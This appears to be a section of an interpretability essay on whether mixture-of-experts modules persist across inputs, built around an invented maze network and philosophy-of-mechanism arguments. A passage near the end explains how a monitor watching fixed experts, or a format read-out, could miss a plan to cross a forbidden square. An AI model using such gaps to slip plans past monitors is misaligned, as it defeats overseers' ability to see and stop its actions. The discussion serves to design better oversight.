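In a mixture-of-experts model, changing only the routing can produce a strong new tendency. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how well models base their answers on a text supplied with the question. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, uses texts with altered facts, so a model that relies on what it learned in training will get the answer wrong.

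Training only the routers, with the experts and all other parameters unchanged, raised OLMoE's share of exactly correct answers on NQ-Swap from 28.1% to 76.4%. All four models tested improved on all five question sets. Some of this improvement may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, but a more lenient score, based on the words an answer shares with the correct one, also rose from 40.5% to 77.8%. The experts could evidently already support this behaviour, but the original routers often didn't select the right ones.

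Bai and colleagues defined the "context-faithful experts" in each layer as those the retrained router selected most often. Disabling them in the retrained model reduced the share of exact answers on NQ-Swap by 73.2% in OLMoE and by 44.2% in another model, MiniCPM. Disabling the same number of experts that the original router had selected most often reduced it less. But the retrained router selects the context-faithful experts more often than those, so a fairer control would be to disable other experts that it selects just as often.

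Each question set also produced its own recognisable pattern of expert selections, yet a router trained on one set improved the model's answers on the others. The tendency to use the supplied text therefore carried over between tasks.

These results do not show that the model has the goal of being faithful to the text. Experts that help copy the relevant phrase into the answer could explain them without any internal state that represents faithfulness as an outcome. The maze mouse offers better evidence of a goal, because it can reach cheese by different routes when the walls change. A comparable test for the language model would block its usual method, for example by leaving out the text and checking whether the model asks for it or looks it up. Bai and colleagues tested only questions whose text was already in the prompt.

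A model that answers from supplied text must still choose which text to use when there are two. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model answered from the second of two documents 51.5% of the time. Steering one direction in its hidden state raised this to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%, while random directions left it almost unchanged. In a Gemma model, similar steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with two for a random direction. An answer from either document would be faithful to the context, so a preference for one document must depend on something more specific than a tendency to use the text.

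## Can a module assembled anew for each input count as a persistent component?

A component persists if researchers can identify it as the same one on different inputs. Whether they can depends on what "the same" means, and at least five criteria are available:

1. **Parameters:** the same weights do the work each time.
2. **Function:** the parts do the same job, whichever weights do it.
3. **Interface:** the parts read their input and write their results in the same format, so the rest of the network can use them in the same way.
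4. **Interventions:** an edit worked out on one input has the same effect on another.
5. **Assembly:** the parts vary, but a fixed rule determines which ones the network uses for which input.

These criteria can disagree, as a small invented case makes clear.

### Two mazes, four experts

Suppose a network moves an agent through mazes and treats each square as a token. One of its layers has ten experts and runs two per token. The router selects experts 3 and 7 on every square of maze A, and experts 5 and 9 on every square of maze B. Both pairs compute a route and write it into the hidden state in the same format. Each square gets one of four patterns of numbers, for up, down, left or right, and later layers use the pattern to move the agent.

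For each maze, the table shows one square where the next step is to the right. An expert's contribution is its routing weight times the strength of the "right" pattern in its output.

| Maze | Expert | Routing weight | Strength of "right" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A | 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to 0.8 in both mazes, so the later layers receive the same signal whichever pair wrote it.

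This network has two planners if we count by parameters, because the pairs have no experts in common, but only one if we count by function or interface. The rule for assembling the planner is also constant, since the router's parameters don't change between mazes and maze A gets experts 3 and 7 every time.

Edits to the plan carry over from one maze to the other, unlike edits to the experts. Replacing the 0.8 of "right" with 0.8 of "up" makes the agent turn upwards in either maze. Silencing expert 3 lowers the signal in maze A from 0.8 to 0.2 but has no effect in maze B, where expert 3 isn't running. Edits to real networks can also transfer partially. For example, the maze-solving mouse followed a moved cheese signal better near its usual path than far from it.

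### Changing the case

Small changes to the case alter the verdicts. In this table, "interventions" means edits to the plan.

| Change | Parameters | Function | Interface | Interventions | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | differ | same | same | carry over | same rule |
| Experts 5 and 9 write the route as coordinates | differ | same | differs | don't carry over | same rule |
| Experts 5 and 9 have memorised one route | differ | differs | same | carry over | same rule |
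| A random draw picks two of the four experts | same only by chance | same | same | carry over | no fixed pairs |
| Experts 3 and 7 run in both mazes but only mark dead ends in B | same | differs | differs | don't carry over | same rule |

If experts 5 and 9 write coordinates, a later part of the network has to read both coordinates and directions. A probe trained on maze A would not detect the plan in maze B, and researchers would have to work out every edit separately for each pair of experts. Both pairs still plan, but there seems to be little use in calling them one component.

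The memorised route is harder to detect, because the agent makes good moves and the plan has the usual format. Blocking a corridor would expose it, because experts 3 and 7 would find a way around the obstacle in maze A, while experts 5 and 9 would keep sending the agent into the new wall.

If two of the four experts are drawn at random and any two can plan any maze, a second run of maze A has only a one in six chance of using the same pair, since there are six possible pairs. The network still has a planner, made up of four interchangeable experts. A component can therefore persist without a fixed link between a maze and a pair.

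Constant parameters are not sufficient either, as the dead-end case shows. That case is plausible, since Lasy and colleagues suggested that one expert can apply separate transformations to different kinds of input.

### What makes parts belong together?

People who study organisms, brains and history have faced the same problem. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) warns that analogies between such different systems can mislead if the similarities are superficial, so each field's answer needs to be checked against how a neural network works.

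Simon's own answer was near-decomposability. University course notes on *The Architecture of Complexity* define a nearly decomposable system as one whose subsystems interact weakly, but not negligibly. Links within a subsystem are generally stronger than links between subsystems.

Experts 3 and 7 run at the same time, but they fail this test and so aren't a subsystem in Simon's sense. Experts in the same layer exchange nothing while they run, so the pair has links only to the layers before and after it. The pair could pass if its members were in successive layers, for instance if expert 3 generated candidate routes and expert 7 compared them one layer later.

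In a 2002 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decomposable System*, Simon described such a system as boxes within boxes, where interactions settle much faster inside a box than between boxes. This description requires parts that interact repeatedly until they settle. It could apply to the Sokoban agents, whose layers run repeatedly before each move, but it applies less readily to most language models, which run each layer once per token.

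*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linear causation is a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear system, a weak link can have a large effect. Routers are an example, because a tiny change in the hidden state can make them select a different expert.

Simon also argued that complex systems are much easier to find if each part can be got right separately. For example, a safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 100¹⁰ combinations, so opening it by trial and error takes 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total.

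A shared format could help training in a similar way. Once the later layers can read the pattern for "right", any expert that writes it in the appropriate places is immediately useful, whichever expert it is paired with. The analogy is loose, because training adjusts parameters step by step rather than by guessing combinations, but it suggests why separately selected experts might come to use a common format.

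Another answer starts from mechanisms. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, reports that philosophers in the mechanistic tradition agree on the basic idea that a mechanism is a physical system of organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute some phenomenon.

The philosopher Carl Craver argues that the phenomenon also determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Anderson, in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* (2015), illustrates this with an accelerating car. The engine, accelerator and fuel tank are components of the mechanism that makes the car accelerate, while the mudflaps and windscreen wipers are just parts of the car.

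If the phenomenon is planning maze A, experts 3 and 7 are components, and experts 5 and 9 are irrelevant. If the phenomenon is planning mazes in general, all four belong to one mechanism, even though only two run at a time. Similarly, a hybrid car may use its electric motor in town and its petrol engine on the motorway, but both are components of the mechanism that moves it. Craver's account therefore allows a single planner with changing parts, but the number of planners depends on how broadly researchers describe the phenomenon.

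Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, considered parts that come together only once. His example is the death of the literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980, after a laundry truck hit him on his way home from lunch with François Mitterrand. Glennan calls this an ephemeral mechanism, for which he gives three conditions:

1. The parts interact in regular ways. Heavy trucks injure the people they hit, whatever name is on the side.
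2. Chance or outside factors may have brought the parts together.
3. The arrangement is short-lived and unstable, and isn't an instance of a recurring type.

In a later paper, Glennan describes the organisation of such mechanisms as "fleeting and one-off".

The combination of experts 3 and 7 is fleeting because it ends once the layer has processed the maze, but it isn't one-off because the router selects both experts again whenever maze A appears. Given Glennan's distinction, the purpose of the assembly criterion is to separate recurring components from coincidences.

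How ephemeral something looks also depends on how finely one describes it. Glennan's example is the First World War. Described as a conflict that began on a particular date, it depended on chance events such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but described as a war between the great powers, it can look like the expected product of stable alliances and an arms race. Similarly, almost any computation in a network happens only once if it is described finely enough. The exact routing weights and activations on one square may never occur again, but two experts write a route in the four patterns in every maze.

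### Parts with changing partners

Brain regions also work in different combinations from task to task. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Anderson argued that brain circuits established for one purpose often take on new uses without losing the old ones. A new use may require new connections to other circuits but little change to the circuit itself.

Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, cite an early brain study of two regions, one temporal and one frontal, that both support recognising faces and directing attention. A parietal region cooperated strongly with the temporal region during the face task, but more strongly with the frontal region during the attention task.

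Anderson calls such temporary groups TALoNs, which the commentary *The Embodied Brain* expands as *Transiently Assembled Local Neural Subsystems*. According to his *Précis of After Phrenology* (2015), each neural element belongs to several overlapping coalitions and has different partners at different times.

The parallel with experts is only partial. Anderson (2018) argues in *Neural Reuse and the Society of Mind* that neural partners constrain each other, selecting some of each other's capacities and suppressing others. Experts in the same layer can't do this. Expert 3 computes the same function of the hidden state whether its partner is expert 7 or expert 9, and only earlier parts of the network can change its input.

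The blog post *Show Me the TALoN! (Thoughts on Raja & Anderson, 2019)* (2019) describes the idea as clear but questions how much it adds to existing explanations of perception and action. Similarly, calling experts 3 and 7 in a neural network a transient subsystem explains little without a way to tell which active parts belong to it.

Recent work on mice suggests that in brains, too, a format can persist after its contents are gone. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) recorded neural activity in mice while the animals matched stimuli from memory. The mice reused certain subspaces of this activity, some for processing new stimuli and others for holding different types of memory. A subspace is a family of activity patterns across many neurons, so it is closer to the four patterns in the maze network than to the experts that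 write them.

In *Functional localisation*, Burnston accepts that brain areas have distinct functions, but argues that an area's function can change with context. Over 93% of cells in the visual area MT, which textbooks describe as representing motion, also represent roughly how far away an object is, and many do so even when nothing moves. Burnston therefore describes MT with an open-ended list of functions, each tied to the contexts in which the area performs it.

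Critics object that such a list can't predict what an area will do in a new context. Burnston replies that the list still provides a starting hypothesis, that the area does one of the things already on it. If the router selects experts 3 and 7 for a new maze C, researchers would start by assuming that these experts plan there too. A test could confirm this, show that the experts contribute nothing, or reveal a new function to add to the list.

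Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, defends a more stable view by separating competence from performance. When a monkey looks at a still picture, the visual area MT keeps its competence to signal motion but doesn't use it.

Researchers could test this distinction in the maze network by forcing maze B through experts 3 and 7. If those experts plan well in maze B, they are competent in both mazes, and the router determines only where they use that competence. If they fail, the two pairs of experts specialize in different mazes.

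Burnston had already answered a similar argument. He holds that to explain behaviour, researchers need to know what a part contributes in the situation at hand, not everything it could do. But someone inspecting a network also needs to know what its unused experts can do, because an expert that is idle now may run on the next input.

### The case for persistence

A module is "assembled anew" only in the sense that the network selects its experts again for each input. The network doesn't build or destroy anything when it moves from maze A to maze B. Experts 5 and 9 keep all their parameters while idle and run again when maze B returns.

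Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) claim in *Circuit Fingerprints* that circuits in transformers are "stable structures encoded in the model's weights", not something the model constructs for each input. On their account, the same components identify the indirect object whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob.

This claim is a premise of the paper, which supports it with citations and doesn't test it directly. The hypothesis that the researchers did test is that an answer word, processed on its own, carries a trace of the circuit that would produce it. Their method has three main steps:

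1. They run "Paris" and "Rome" through a model separately and subtract one hidden state from the other. The result is a direction that distinguishes the two answers.
2. They run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how each attention head's and MLP's output changes between the prompts.
3. They score each part by how strongly its change points along the answer direction, then trace back which earlier parts influenced the important ones.

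They tried the method on four dense models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On the indirect-object task, its circuits scored 0.96 to 0.99 on a measure of how much of the model's performance they preserve, where 1 means all of it. Established gradient-based methods did about as well or slightly better.

Steering with the directions could also change answers. On 100 indirect-object prompts, it reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.014, while activation patching reduced it to zero. A direction taken from isolated words therefore worked in many sentences, which is evidence for a shared format and for interventions that transfer across contexts.

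The same approach gave less consistent results for emotions. On average, a classifier matched 69.8% of replies to the intended emotion with steering, compared with 53.1% with a written instruction. For anger, however, the share fell from 55.1% with the instruction to 24.5% with steering.

None of this establishes that every prompt uses the same circuit. The circuit scores describe whole sets of prompts, and several routes can lead to the same output format, as in the two mazes. Other results count against a strong version of the claim. GPT-2's layer-9 head receives different signals for different name orders, and many circuits transfer in only one direction.

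Being in the weights is also too weak a criterion for persistence. Every traceable circuit in a trained network depends on its weights, including the circuit for recalling a memorised route, so everything the network does would count as persistent. The weights matter for this argument only if researchers can say which weights are used for planning and when.

Barack argues that another reason to take temporary assemblies seriously is that some brain processes build them to perform a function, so an assembly can have that function even when it fails to perform it. A router's choice of expert is weaker evidence of function, because load balancing can also influence which expert the router selects.

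### A planner in everything that behaves well?

A purely functional criterion risks being trivial. If a lasting planner only has to produce good moves, then any network that keeps reaching the exit has one, because the network as a whole would count, as would a lookup table.

Burnston describes a similar problem for neuroscientists who hope to find a single computation that a brain area performs in every context. The most general descriptions of this kind, known as canonical computations, apply to virtually all brain areas, so they can't distinguish one area from another. The description "turns information about the maze into useful signals" has the same defect, because it applies to expert 3 but also to most other parts of the network.

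Defenders of the functional criterion can reply that an agent's good behaviour isn't enough to show that it contains a planner. A planner has to represent a route before the agent moves, evaluate alternatives, and revise the route when a wall appears. The functional description should also be specific enough to exclude parts that do other jobs. Burnston distinguishes the visual areas MT and V4 this way. Both represent depth, but only V4 can represent curves that bulge towards the viewer.

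Success on a large random sample of new mazes rules out a pure lookup table. A 10×10 grid in which every square is either wall or floor has 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no network could store a route for each. But the network could still be using a rule of thumb, such as following the right-hand wall. To exclude that, researchers have to find a route inside the network and change it, as they did with the Sokoban agents.

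This reply answers the objection by making the functional criterion nontrivial. But the criterion can then no longer stand alone, because finding and changing a route also involves the network's format and how the network responds to interventions.

### A part that nobody can find again

A component that researchers can't find again is of little use for inspection. Suppose someone wants a warning whenever the agent plans to cross a forbidden square, and monitors experts 3 and 7 to get it. The monitor works in maze A, but in maze B both experts are idle, so it gives no warning even if the plan crosses that square.

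de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, press a more radical version of this point for brains. They argue that the task affects what counts as a part in the first place, as well as what each part does. In one experiment they cite, people watched videos and looked for either humans or vehicles. The tuning of almost every region of the cortex shifted with the target.

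They also emphasise degeneracy, where different neural processes can produce equivalent behaviour. In one study, native speakers of Chinese and English performed equally well on simple arithmetic but had markedly different patterns of brain activity. The two mazes also show equal performance from different parts, but within one network rather than across different people.

Artificial networks are easier to inspect in that their architecture fixes the boundaries of experts and neurons, so only functional groups can shift with the task. Researchers can also record the router's choices to see which pair of experts is active for each input.

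A better solution is to monitor the plan instead of the experts. One read-out for the four patterns works in both mazes, and it would work for any other pair of experts that writes in the same format. The same later layers read the patterns in both mazes, so someone who wanted to stop the agent from acting on its plans could intervene there without knowing which experts had written them.

Changing how a network makes plans takes more work when its route varies with the input, because an edit confined to one route leaves the others unchanged. But researchers don't need a separate edit for each set of experts. A hypothetical layer that uses two of its ten experts for each input has 45 possible pairs, and an edit to one expert applies in every pair that includes it, although its effect may depend on the other expert.

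This solution fails if an untested pair of experts uses another format. If maze C were routed to experts 2 and 8 and they wrote the plan as coordinates, the monitor would miss it without signaling an error. The objection rules out monitoring a fixed pair of experts, but how much it weakens the case for monitoring the format depends on how often new inputs lead to a different format.

### Is the router the lasting component?

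If the experts change from maze to maze, the router might seem to be the persistent component. Its parameters are the same for every maze, and its choices are easy to record.

The router doesn't do the planning itself. If researchers replaced experts 3 and 7 with untrained ones, the router would still select the replacements for maze A, but no usable route would appear in the hidden state. On Craver's account, the router is a component of the planning mechanism just as the accelerator is a component of the mechanism that makes a car speed up.

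Anderson's criticism of Craver allows the router to belong to the planning mechanism without being part of the planner. He distinguishes a system from the mechanism behind its activity, which can include things outside the system. When people ask a friend for a reminder, for example, the friend is arguably part of the mechanism by which they remember. A later section of the same paper, *Constitution and constraint*, gives an example from the retina, where the mechanism that makes one branch of a cell respond to the direction of motion includes branches of neighbouring cells.

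Real models also have many routers, one for each mixture layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48. Each router's choice depends on the hidden state produced by the layers before it.

The rule that maps a maze to a set of experts is therefore spread across every router up to that point and everything that shapes the hidden state between them. For a late layer, this includes most of the network.

The assembly criterion is weakened because some fixed rule determines everything a network computes once training is over. Requiring "the same standing rule" may therefore be as easy to satisfy as requiring that a module be "stored in the weights". The criterion becomes informative if researchers can state the rule briefly, such as "mazes with loops go to experts 5 and 9", and use it to predict routing choices on new inputs.

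Current evidence suggests that researchers can only partly explain routing by recognisable properties of the text. Labzin and colleagues' linear rule predicts many of a layer's experts, but it does so from the routing state in the previous layer, not from a property of the text. Lasy and colleagues described experts by such properties, but their descriptions left much of the routing unexplained.

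If the meaning of MT's signals changes with context, the areas that receive them have to respond differently. Burnston therefore expects the brain to have mechanisms that manage these shifts, a further job that a router doesn't do. In *Getting over Atomism*, he treats the principles behind such context-specific divisions of labour as something to be explained.

A router chooses which experts write to the hidden state, but later layers don't receive that choice as an input. When all experts use the same format, later layers can read the hidden state without it. If experts 5 and 9 used a different format, such as coordinates, the hidden state would also have to contain a signal for how to read them. Researchers could look for that signal by copying a plan from the hidden state for maze B into the hidden state for maze A and checking whether later layers still read it as coordinates.

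A dense network has no router, but it can also use different neurons for different mazes and write the plans in one format. If the router were the persistent component, a mixture-of-experts model could have a persistent planner and such a dense network couldn't, even if the same edits worked on both. The shared format and the layers that read it are better candidates, because both kinds of network can have them.
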